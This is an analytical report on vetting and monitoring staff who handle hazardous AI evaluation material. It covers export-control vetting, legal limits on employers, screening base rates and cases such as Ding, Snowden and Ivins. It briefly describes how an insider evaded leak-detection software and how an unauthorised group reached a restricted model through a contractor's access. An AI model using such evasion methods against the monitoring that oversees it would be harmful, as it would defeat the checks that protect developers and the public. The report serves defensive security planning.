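US law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States as an export to that employee's country, called a "deemed export". Companies manage the risk with a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may see what. Khawam and Schnabel say an AI model complicates such plans because it can produce controlled information that nobody had stored. Access logs in other industries record who opened which stored files, but they want AI companies to instead log what people ask internal models and what the models reply. This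 problem can arise in chemical and biological evaluations, where the replies may be controlled even if the model isn't.

They would match the vetting to the access:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists of restricted people.
- People who query unreleased models, or who run CBRN or cyber evaluations, would also go through a review of their "substantive contacts" with certain countries.
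- The few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the strictest checks. These could include a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and an assessment based on the parts of SEAD 4 that deal with foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability.

The contacts test comes from section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting military technology. The reviewer looks for regular travel to the listed countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, continuing business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests the person might pass material on. Nationality alone doesn't bar someone from access.

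Amsel's weekly letters to Shanghai would prompt questions under this test, although she is an American citizen with a clearance. A Chinese-born colleague who left as a child and has no remaining ties might pass easily. The test seems a better guide to risk than citizenship. But section 126.18 was written for foreign companies that receive American technology and employ people of other nationalities. An American company can borrow its questions, but passing the test doesn't replace an export licence where the law requires one. Khawam and Schnabel accept that some roles will still need licences, and that companies may have to keep Chinese nationals out of certain CBRN evaluations.

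The list of countries is also a weakness. AsiaOne reports that the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. Saudi Arabia isn't on the ITAR list, so a reviewer who applied the test literally would have had no reason to ask about that contact. An evaluation team would do better to ask about contact with any foreign government or rival company.

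It should also ask everyone in the role, because a team trying to prevent leaks has no reason to exempt citizens. Khawam and Schnabel concentrate on foreign persons because they are concerned with keeping foreign employees at work under export law.

### What an employer lacks

A government investigator can search FBI, immigration and intelligence agency records. An employer usually buys a report from a background-check company, which may miss a conviction in a county it didn't search.

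The lack of counterintelligence data matters most when someone discloses a foreign contact. If Amsel tells her company about the colleague in Shanghai, it has no way to find out whether he reports to an intelligence service. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* argues that sharing government intelligence and security expertise would help AI companies protect their systems. According to Constantin, AI companies have also been hiring people from US intelligence. Former officers may recognise a recruitment attempt, but they can't give the company access to their old agency's files.

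Private employers have weaker legal powers than governments to vet people. Someone who lies to an employer about a foreign bank account usually risks only the job, but the same lie on an SF-86, the US security clearance form, could lead to prison. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors. A rejected candidate can also sue a company over its reasons, on grounds that courts would seldom consider in a clearance case.

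California, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, adds the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA). It applies when an employer pays an outside agency to report on someone's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Khawam and Schnabel cite Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. Lyons said the law can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it's about.

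The right to a copy of a background report is useful because these reports sometimes confuse people with similar names. The law relaxes these duties when an employer already suspects someone of misconduct, so it mainly obstructs routine secret checks on people nobody suspects. A company can avoid some of the duties by doing the research itself, though California also generally entitles people to see public records that an employer collects about them. An open review of contacts would probably be enough for most evaluation staff. A company can ask a grader about her foreign ties, write down the answers and let her correct them.

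Anti-discrimination law limits how the company can use those answers. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers from rejecting people because of their national origin, and the Immigration and Nationality Act protects citizens, refugees, asylees and many permanent residents from rejection over their citizenship status. Both laws make exceptions for certain requirements that the government imposes, such as a security clearance, but not for a company's own vetting policy.

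Employers have got this wrong while trying to follow export rules. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of demanding extra documents from permanent residents as part of its export checks. Asking everyone in a role the same questions, and recording the conduct or contact behind each refusal, makes a company easier to defend but doesn't remove the risk, because questions about ties to China will still affect some groups of employees much more than others.

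### The vetting help Washington offered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, could fill some of these gaps. It orders the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. Their 120-day deadline passed in early October.

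The memorandum lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the things that the partnerships "may include", alongside threat intelligence, joint red-teaming and better protection for data centres. The agencies could therefore meet the deadline without vetting anyone. The memorandum also depends on available funds and gives companies no right to demand help.

By early December 2026, there was little public sign that any AI company had received government help with vetting. On 30 November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, were still urging the U.S. government to treat the labs' security as its own responsibility instead of a private business decision. This is weak evidence that no company had received help, since agencies might well keep such arrangements quiet.

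Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could help by sending the company only a recommendation on access and keeping the sensitive information itself. They argue that this would reduce the conflict with state law, and that Congress could also override ICRAA's procedures for a few defined roles.

A recommendation without reasons would be hard to challenge. If the government has confused Amsel's colleague with a namesake, neither the colleague nor the company will see the mistake. An applicant for a clearance normally gets written reasons and an appeal, and an AI company's employee should have something similar, even if the reasons leave out secret sources. It would also help if the company treated the recommendation as grounds for moving someone to other work, not automatically for dismissing them.

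### What the EU code asks

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI was published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to the parameters of unreleased models. The checks also cover people with access to the systems that control who can reach those parameters. A developer may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective.

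The code doesn't specify how thorough the checks should be. Like the SL5 levels, the checks are tied to access to the model, so they don't cover a contractor who reads every answer key but can't access the parameters. EU data protection law lets private employers process criminal records only where EU or national law authorises it, so a company with offices in several countries may not be able to run the same check in each.

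### Three people, three sets of checks

Suppose Amsel's company has to vet three people. A virologist from a London university will spend two weeks reviewing answer keys on a company laptop in a locked room. An evaluation engineer runs tests on an unreleased model with reduced safeguards and reads the transcripts, but two other people must first approve each session. A storage administrator maintains the servers that hold the test archive and the model weights, and can restore any backup.

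The table gives one reasonable way to divide the checks, as far as local law allows them.

| Check | Visiting virologist | Evaluation engineer | Storage administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, immigration status and restricted-party lists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Work history | Confirmation from her university and one referee | Past employers and two referees | Past employers and in-depth interviews with referees |
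| Criminal record | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign contacts | A short questionnaire and a conversation | A full review | A full review, with documents to support the answers |
| Finances | No | No | Yes |
| Repeat checks | Before any further visit | About once a year | About once a year, with automated alerts in between |
| Continuing duties | To report anyone who asks about the work | To report foreign contacts and second jobs | The engineer's duties, plus notice of foreign travel |

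The schemes would treat the virologist differently. Khawam and Schnabel would probably review her contacts, because she is a foreign person working on a biological evaluation. The SL5 draft would place her low, and the EU code wouldn't require a check. The table follows Khawam and Schnabel because she will remember some of the answers when she leaves. It omits her finances because she can't copy anything and will be gone in two weeks. The company also needs to settle the export question before she arrives, because vetting her wouldn't make an unlicensed release legal.

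The engineer stays in the middle column only because the approval rule prevents him from switching off the safeguards alone. If he could, Khawam and Schnabel's scheme would put him in the same column as the administrator. He may still learn more than either of the others, because he can ask the model new questions, so someone should review samples of his sessions as well as his contacts.

The administrator needs the most thorough vetting because she can copy everything, even if she knows no biology and never opens a test file. If the company moved the weights to other servers and gave the archive's encryption keys to the compartment's owner, the administrator would need no deeper vetting than the engineer. The files would also be safer, even if the vetting had missed something.

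## How far vetting and monitoring reduce insider risk

The storage administrator could pass all those checks and still turn out to be a thief, and a harmless applicant could fail them. How often each mistake happens depends on how accurate the checks are and how rare thieves are among applicants.

### What a good screen would achieve

The figures here are assumptions, chosen to show how the arithmetic works. Suppose one in 1,000 applicants to a hazardous evaluation team would deliberately steal or sell test material, and that vetting catches 70 per cent of these people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

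If 1,000 people apply and the company rejects everyone flagged, it turns away about 51. About 50 of them are harmless, and an average of 0.7 are serious risks. The rate of serious risks is about 3 per 10,000 among the 949 people admitted, compared with 10 per 10,000 among applicants. For a team of 60, the chance of including at least one such person falls from about 6 per cent to 2 per cent.

The table keeps the same screen and changes only how common serious risks are.

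| Serious risks among applicants | Harmless people rejected for each real risk caught | Serious risks per 10,000 before screening | Serious risks per 10,000 admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 100 | 32 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 71 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 7,000 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The screen removes about two-thirds of the risk in every row, but the number of harmless people it rejects for each thief it catches rises steeply as thieves become rarer. A company can avoid most of those rejections by investigating flagged applicants before deciding. Suppose investigators clear 90 per cent of the flagged applicants who are harmless and 10 per cent of those who are real risks. The company then rejects about six of the 1,000 applicants instead of 51, and the rate of thieves among those admitted rises only from 3.2 to 3.7 per 10,000.

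Cutting a compartment from 60 readers to 12, as in the earlier leak calculation, would remove slightly more of the expected serious risks than this screen does, without accusing anyone.

### The polygraph figures

The US National Research Council's review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) contains a similar calculation for a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, which is also a rate of one in 1,000. It shows the results of setting the test either to catch most spies or to accuse few loyal people.

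| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Accuse few loyal people | 2 | 39 | 8 |

If we interpolate between these settings, a polygraph that caught 70 per cent of spies would wrongly fail about 10 per cent of loyal employees, twice the rate assumed for the company's screen. Even these figures are optimistic, because the National Research Council deliberately assumed better accuracy than the research supported. The 57 studies it drew on all dealt with specific incidents, typically mock crimes. An employee who knows whether he took a file home yesterday may be less sure how to answer a screening question about whether he has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person.

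The Council concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in employee screening. Doctors who screen people for rare conditions with imperfect tests usually have a more accurate test for anyone who tests positive. The polygraph has no such follow-up, so the Council wanted agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, in 2006 the department stopped using polygraphs to screen employees without a specific cause.

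Most American companies can't use the polygraph, but the same arithmetic applies to any method of picking out rare thieves, including interviews, questionnaires and software that scores employees for risk. The Council also warned that people who trust a screening method too much may relax their other precautions.

### When American spies turned

*Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* reviews research by PERSEREC, the Pentagon's personnel security research centre, and others. It reports that all but one of more than 200 convicted American spies appear to have started their jobs without harmful intentions. The exception was Ana Montes, a defence intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba. The others seem to have been rightly cleared at first and to have developed debts, grievances or divided loyalties later.

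PERSEREC's data on offenders' ages fit this account. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 people who committed espionage or related offences. Of the 67 who began after 1989, 51 per cent were at least 40 when they started, whereas more than half of those who began in the 1980s were under 30. Age doesn't show how long someone had held a clearance, but people who start spying in their forties have often had time for their lives to change since they were first vetted.

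These figures can't show that checks at hiring are useless. Applicants rejected at that stage never got access to secrets, so they don't appear in the data. The data also omit spies who were never caught, and it is hard to establish decades later what someone intended when they joined.

If most insiders turn after they are hired, a one-time check can stop few of them. Suppose ten people who join a company will eventually steal test material, but only one intends to on arrival. A screen that catches 70 per cent of people with bad intentions will stop 0.7 of the ten on average, and even a perfect screen would stop only one. A good investigation may do somewhat better by noticing weaknesses, such as heavy debts, that could lead someone to steal later.

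Continuous vetting is meant to catch people who become a threat after they are cleared. The old system largely relied on people with Top Secret clearances to report their own problems between reviews. Some convicted spies said they had regarded the five years between reviews as a chance to misbehave, and some planned to leave before the next one. If someone becomes a threat at a random point in a five-year cycle, the next review is two and a half years away on average, compared with six months under yearly reviews. Automated checks can shorten the wait further, but only if the change in the person leaves a record.

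Checks on finances and foreign contacts often miss insiders. Herbig found that 68 per cent of the offenders who began after 1989 received no payment, so a search for unexplained wealth would have found nothing in most of these cases. About 60 per cent volunteered, and only about a quarter of the whole group were recruited by a foreign intelligence service. A review of foreign contacts may therefore find nothing suspicious until the person has decided to betray a secret. Money was still the most common motive, at 28 per cent, so it is worth checking for serious debts among people who can copy a whole archive.

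Constant monitoring also keeps producing false alarms. Suppose software wrongly flags 5 per cent of a 60-person team each year, and one person in 1,000 becomes a thief each year. The team will investigate about three innocent people a year and have a real thief about once in 17 years, which is roughly 50 false alarms for each thief. Someone who stays for ten years has a 40 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

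AI may help investigators sort through more data, but it can't easily overcome this problem. Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat*, examined such systems for nuclear sites and found too few known insider cases to test them properly. Developers therefore test them on substitutes that may not resemble real attacks. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* considers a reliable model for predicting spies statistically impossible, because there have been only about 200 convictions among more than 20 million people who have held clearances, or one in 100,000. That rate counts only convictions among people the government had already vetted, so it isn't a good estimate for freelance graders. The one-in-1,000 assumption is a hundred times higher and may be too pessimistic.

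For a grader on a two-week contract, initial vetting matters more relative to continuous vetting, because she has little time to turn against the company while she is still reading test material. She may also turn against it after she leaves, when the company no longer has any reason to monitor her.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

The FBI held Bruce Ivins responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters. He was a microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, where he held a security clearance and worked with dangerous pathogens. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

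In July 2009 a federal judge authorised a panel of experts to examine Ivins's mental health and suggest ways to prevent similar attacks, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case*. In a redacted report published in 2011, the panel concluded that his decades of mental problems should have kept him from getting a clearance or working with dangerous pathogens, Lawfare reported. The Washington Times (2011) reported that he hadn't disclosed his mental illness on medical forms and that officials hadn't followed up on his troubling behaviour. According to Good Morning America, the panel found that the disqualifying information was already in his medical record and that officials could have obtained it.

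If the panel was right, the Army had a good enough rule and failed to apply it. More detailed questions wouldn't have helped much, because Ivins concealed the answers. Someone needed to compare what he wrote on the forms with what his doctors knew.

Both the case and the panel warrant caution. A separate National Academy of Sciences review in 2011 found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax in the letters had come from. The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reported that the panel's chairman, Gregory Saathoff, was a longtime FBI consultant who had proposed the panel himself. The FBI supplied the case files and paid $38,000 in expenses for the nine members, who volunteered their time. Saathoff said no government agency had reviewed or altered the report before it was finished.

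An article in The Hospitalist objected to experts combining these roles, because close ties to investigators can bias their opinions. It also warned that Ivins's unpleasant traits might persuade readers that he was guilty. That seems a fair criticism of using the psychological profile as proof of guilt, but it doesn't affect the narrower finding that officials failed to check a medical history they were entitled to see.

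The panel also had hindsight. An adjudicator who didn't know about the letters would have seen a troubled scientist, and very few troubled scientists attack anyone. About a quarter of adults experience clinical levels of anxiety or depression at some point, according to *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*. In a team of 60, a rule that treated any such history as a warning would flag about 15 people. It would also encourage staff to avoid treatment or lie about it. The US government refuses or revokes only about five clearances in every 100,000 solely because of a psychological condition.

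A private company can reasonably respond to the Ivins case by asking about conduct at work, such as threats or an obsession with a colleague, and making sure that somebody follows up. It should not take the case as a reason to seek psychiatric records, which it usually has no right to see. Controls on the pathogens, such as a two-person rule, might also have helped without anyone having to judge Ivins's mental state.

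### Edward Snowden

Snowden had also passed the government's checks. He worked for the CIA before becoming an NSA contractor, and a private firm reinvestigated him in 2011 for his Top Secret clearance. According to press reports, a later government review criticised the investigators for not verifying his account of an earlier security violation and for learning little from anyone except his mother and girlfriend.

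A more thorough background investigation might have delayed Snowden, but it's unclear what investigators would have found. The House intelligence committee reported in 2016 that he began downloading documents in bulk in July 2012, about two weeks after a dispute with managers. The committee portrayed him as a disgruntled employee, while Snowden says he wanted to expose unlawful surveillance. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which he had revealed, went beyond what Congress had authorised.

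Under either account, the government had cleared Snowden before he began taking documents. He told the South China Morning Post that he took his last job, at Booz Allen Hamilton in 2013, to get access to information about the NSA's hacking. The company thus hired someone who held a valid clearance but already intended to take secrets. An evaluation company that accepts another organisation's vetting of a contractor runs a similar risk, and should at least ask when that vetting took place and whether anything has happened since.

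Limits on bulk copying would probably have helped more against Snowden than a better background check, because they don't depend on knowing a person's motives. The NSA's later two-person rule for administrators had the same advantage. A trusted way to raise concerns could also help if a leaker acts from conscience. An evaluator who believes a company is hiding a dangerous test result has less reason to take the transcripts to a journalist if she can take them to an independent reviewer with access to the compartment. Snowden says he raised his concerns internally and got nowhere, which the NSA disputes, so a company should keep a record of every complaint and its reply.

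### Warning signs that nobody acted on

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects mistakes from intelligence, banking, nuclear plants and other fields. It warns managers not to assume that insider threats happen only elsewhere, or that a background check has solved the problem. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had been a trusted employee for many years.

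Even a loyal person can become an insider threat if coerced. In 2004 thieves in Northern Ireland stole £26 million from a bank whose vault took two managers to open. They held both managers' families hostage and forced the managers to help. No background check could have prevented this. A team could give its custodians a discreet way to signal duress, and delay large exports so that others have time to intervene.

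Colleagues often notice a problem without acting on it. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombing to colleagues and superiors for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Removing him would have taken a lot of work, some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look discriminatory, and he was about to transfer to another base. Bunn and Sagan note that the military has a phrase, "packaged for export", for praising a poor performer so that another unit will take him. Hasan's formal reviews were all positive, and an official who later looked into his emails to an extremist relied on those reviews.

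If a team quietly stops using a contract grader who kept copies of answer keys, the agency that supplied him may send him to another evaluator. Contracts should require the team to report such conduct to the agency, and the agency to tell later clients, as far as employment law allows.

Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97 per cent of the insiders had worried supervisors or colleagues before the attack. In 92 per cent of cases, the attack followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, dispute, demotion or transfer. Investigators found these warning signs after the attacks, and the figures don't measure how many other employees behaved in the same way and did nothing wrong. If one person in 1,000 is a saboteur and a tenth of the rest also worry their colleagues, about 100 harmless people will show warning signs for every saboteur.

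Warning signs are a better reason to talk to an employee than to accuse them. Bad events at work are especially useful warning signs because the company knows about them in advance. It can reduce an employee's access before telling them they have lost their job, and check their recent downloads without searching their private life.

False alarms do harm when they lead people to ignore real ones. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee, where the government stores bomb-grade uranium. They set off several alarms, but guards had become used to ignoring alarms because a new detection system was producing ten times as many false ones as the old system. A team whose monitoring produces more alerts than its staff can investigate could start ignoring real alerts too.

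Insiders also learn how the monitoring works. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. According to one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41 per cent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. The people who run an evaluation team's logs and alerts therefore need someone who doesn't report to them to check their conduct.

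### Incidents at AI companies

The best-documented case of theft at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Google hired him in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he began uploading that information to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. In June 2022 the head of a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer. Prosecutors said he later founded his own company in China while still working for Google.

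In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions but not the theft convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that Ding's alleged ties were to Chinese companies, which the law doesn't treat as the state.

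On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay almost $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). By October he was appealing, and the State Department had sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

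A background check when Google hired Ding would probably have found nothing, because prosecutors say he first stole files three years later. Compartments would have done little to protect files he needed for his job. The most useful control would have been blocking uploads from work laptops to personal accounts, or alerting someone to repeated uploads. Prosecutors said Ding evaded Google's leak-detection software by copying text into a notes application and converting it to PDFs. Software that tracks where data goes is harder to evade this way than software that searches for particular files.

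Google could also have compared records it already had. Ding was allegedly in China for almost five months from October 2022, attending investor meetings. In December 2023, another employee allegedly scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States while Ding was in China. Ding could have lied under a rule requiring staff to report travel and outside jobs, but security staff should look into any employee whose badge is scanned in California on the same day their account logs in from Beijing.

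In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached the model on the day the restricted programme began, through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. This brief, second-hand account leaves open whether someone at the contractor shared the access deliberately, carelessly or not at all.

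Vetting the contractor's staff would have helped only if one of them had acted deliberately. Tying each login to a named person and a physical security key would have helped in more of the possible cases, and so would alerts for unfamiliar users or devices. The same essay describes two accidental exposures at Anthropic in March 2026. A misconfigured website system revealed information about Mythos Preview, and the company mistakenly published source code for its programming tool, Claude Code. Background checks don't prevent such mistakes, but having a second person check each release might.

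Initial vetting is more useful against people who lie about who they are. Constantin reports that Anthropic, in a filing before its stock market listing in November 2026, said people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. These applicants don't fit the pattern of American spies who joined honestly and turned later. The risk is probably greatest with remote graders, who may never meet anyone from the company. An evaluation team should confirm identity documents in person or through a trusted local agent, and make sure the person who passed the interview is the one who does the work.

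Anthropic has also recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its staff, according to the Financial Times report that Constantin summarises. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. The report does not show how many thefts, if any, these recruits have prevented. Their jobs may give them wide access to information about employees, so they need independent supervision too.

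As far as public accounts show, none of these incidents involved weapons-related test items. Ding took commercial secrets, and the Mythos Preview group gained access to a model. The incidents help show how people get material out of AI companies, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often someone will steal an answer key. Leaked test items could also be harder to detect than stolen trade secrets, which may turn up in a rival's product. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* cites a study of insiders who took sensitive material, in which 73 per cent used no technical means and eleven people memorised what they later passed on.

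### Deterrence, resentment and silence

Vetting can deter theft even if it never catches a thief. A person with something to hide may not apply, and an employee who expects to be caught may decide not to steal. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably had some deterrent value and also led people to admit past violations. These benefits depend on employees believing that the test works, whether or not it does.

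The spies who waited for gaps between reviews evidently took the reviews seriously, which is some evidence of deterrence. But their waiting also shows that a predictable check may affect only the timing of an offense. Random checks of export logs would be harder for a thief to plan around. Ding's sentence suggests that a company shouldn't rely much on the courts for deterrence, since each theft count carried up to ten years in prison and he received less than one year in total.

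Intrusive monitoring can also make people less willing to help. Employees often keep quiet about a colleague because they don't want to be an informer, fear retaliation, worry that the colleague will lose his job or assume somebody else has reported him. Staff who think the company treats every report as an accusation have another reason to say nothing. The National Research Council also warned that organisations may lose skilled people who are falsely suspected or fear they will be.

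Some workplace research supports this concern. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* cites a survey in which 59 per cent of burned-out employees followed security rules, compared with 80 per cent of other employees. Another study found that people who felt safe speaking up were more likely to report unethical behaviour. Both findings are correlations, and neither study tested whether security monitoring caused resentment. People who already dislike their employer may both break rules and complain about being watched.

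Whether the benefits of monitoring outweigh this damage depends on how many thieves colleagues would otherwise report. Suppose monitoring would catch 30 per cent of thieves and colleagues would independently report 40 per cent. Together they would miss 42 per cent (0.7 × 0.6). If more intrusive monitoring caught 45 per cent but halved reporting to 20 per cent, they would miss 44 per cent (0.55 × 0.8). The company would have spent more money, upset its staff and become slightly less safe. If reporting fell only to 35 per cent, they would miss about 36 per cent (0.55 × 0.65), and the company would be safer than before.

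The case for monitoring is stronger for the test material than for employees' private lives. Most graders would probably accept a record of every answer key they open, especially if the company explains it at the read-in. Reading their personal social media accounts would be more intrusive and reveal little about what they had copied.

The response to an alert also affects whether people will cooperate. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* recommends that a group including security, personnel and psychology specialists investigate quickly, offer help to anyone who is struggling and promptly clear people who pose no threat. A small evaluation team can't employ all these specialists, but it can arrange to call on them. It should also tell staff what it monitors and who sees the results.

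Promises to report aren't enough to show that this works. In a university experiment that the same review describes, only 20 per cent of the people who had said they would report sexual harassment did so when it happened. A team can instead count the concerns staff raise each year, including requests for help with their own problems. If a team of 60 adds monitoring and then hears no concerns for a year, its managers should ask whether people have stopped raising them.

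## What vetting costs in hiring and staffing

Vetting also delays the work. A team that runs hazardous evaluations often needs a specialist for only a few weeks, and the US government can take most of a year to give one a security clearance.

### Waiting times and prices

An employee of a Pentagon contractor waits an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 for a Secret one. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reported these figures after officials from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) presented them to an industry committee in 2026. The 243 days include 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate.

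Some official figures are much shorter, mostly because they measure something else. The table lists the contractor figures alongside those in the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who oversee federal vetting.

| What the figure measures | Secret, or moderate risk | Top Secret, or high risk | Cases counted |
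|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary decision that someone may start work, April–June 2026 | 11 days | 24 days | Those that agencies reported |
| DCSA's investigation only, April–June 2026 | 57 days | 82 days | All |
| Whole process across government, January–March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days | Fastest 90% |
| Whole process for Pentagon contractors, 2026 | 197 days | 243 days | All |

Leaving out the slowest tenth of cases lowers the government-wide figure, but is unlikely to account for the whole gap between 148 and 243 days, because those cases would have to take an average of three years. So contractors probably do wait longer than other applicants. Even without the slowest cases, the government-wide figures are about twice the official targets of 40 and 75 days.

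These numbers are probably not accurate to the day. Jones notes in *DCSA Processing Times* that government auditors checked 42 official timeliness statistics from 2024 and found 36 inaccurate. Agencies say they have since corrected the calculation.

The trend is clearer than the exact level. Czyz (2026) told Congress in *Personnel Vetting* that the fastest 90 per cent of Top Secret cases took 127 days in late 2022 and 206 in early 2025. That figure has since fallen to 148. According to *Overbaugh Written Statement* (Overbaugh, 2026), DCSA's backlog fell from a peak of 725,000 cases in April 2018 to about 100,000 in January 2026. By June it had risen to 121,000. A supplement to the council's report puts it at over 152,000 and attributes much of the rise to continuous vetting alerts that need follow-up. Monitoring cleared staff and vetting new hires now compete for the same investigators.

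Government agencies wait in the same queue. In September 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had about 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

The investigations themselves are fairly cheap. Under DCSA's (2025) price list for the year from October 2026, a civilian agency pays $455 for a Secret clearance investigation and $5,890 for a Top Secret one. Priority service adds about 8 per cent to the Top Secret price, and inquiries abroad can add $990, which might well apply to a biologist who had worked in Shanghai. Continuous vetting then costs $83.40 a year.

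Waiting for a clearance costs far more than the investigation. A specialist paid $150,000 a year earns about $100,000 during a 243-day wait for a Top Secret clearance. She can probably do other useful work in that time, but if the delay wastes even a tenth of it, the company loses about $10,000, which is more than the investigation costs.

In January 2023, Britain's National Audit Office reported that the government's vetting agency aimed to finish most Security Checks within 25 days and most Developed Vetting cases within 95, but had repeatedly missed those targets. If the agency now meets them, a British team waits much less than an American one, but the 2023 targets are poor evidence of waiting times in late 2026.

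All these delays are long compared with the time evaluators get with a new model. Two outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week, so even a 24-day preliminary decision would have come too late. A team that needs cleared people for a test before release must have them ready before the developer offers the model. Delays matter less for writing the test, because a team can start months ahead and use the same items on several models.

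### The claim that AI cuts months to hours

Mark Nehmer, who works on analytics and innovation at DCSA, spoke at a conference in Virginia about using AI for parts of the clearance review, according to Developments Today's *Pentagon clearance agency outlines a narrower but important AI role*. AI would make small, separate decisions within a case, then pass each to a human analyst with the evidence for it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the same remarks in June 2026 under the headline *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, which suggested that long waits for vetting were about to end.

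This is believable for one task, since software can compare an applicant's list of addresses with public records far faster than a person can. But a conference remark about what AI could do for parts of a review is not evidence that whole cases now take hours, and the official figures for the same quarter do not show cases finishing that quickly.

Speeding up one step also has a limited effect on the total wait. If AI eliminated the 97-day investigation of a contractor, the applicant would still wait 146 days for the other two steps. If it eliminated adjudication instead, she would wait 117 days.

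DCSA's high-risk investigations took 157 days in the summer of 2025 and 67 in the spring of 2026, on the older measure that leaves out the slowest tenth. Most of that improvement came before Nehmer spoke, and the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) credits reforms at DCSA in general. Some agencies also let software adjudicate simple cases, which the council says gets people to work weeks sooner. Hiring managers can hope to save weeks, but they should still plan for vetting to take months.

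### A virologist for eight weeks

Suppose Ruth Amsel's company needs a second virologist two days a week for eight weeks. The virologist's start date depends mostly on whether the material is classified and whether she may begin before the checks are complete.

The table counts days from the decision to hire her. The 10 days for the company's own checks and the 50 days for a temporary clearance are assumptions. Jones found no published waiting time for contractors' temporary clearances, and warns against quoting the figure for the government's preliminary decisions instead, because those are a separate procedure.

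| Route | Work starts | Work ends |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own checks, unclassified answer keys | Day 10 | Day 66 |
| Preliminary decision, high-risk but unclassified job at a government institute | Day 24 | Day 80 |
| Temporary Secret clearance, contractor | Day 50 | Day 106 |
| Final Secret clearance, contractor | Day 197 | Day 253 |
| Final Top Secret clearance, contractor | Day 243 | Day 299 |

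Without provisional access, the company waits 243 days for 16 days of Top Secret work. If the developer plans to release its model in four months, neither final clearance will arrive in time.

People in government already commonly start work before the final vetting decision. The council estimates that about 80 per cent of those going through vetting do so, though only about half of agencies supplied data. They start after a quick review of their forms, fingerprints and the records most likely to reveal a problem. Overbaugh told Congress that DCSA would also expand the use of temporary Secret clearances, with software applying set rules to decide who qualifies.

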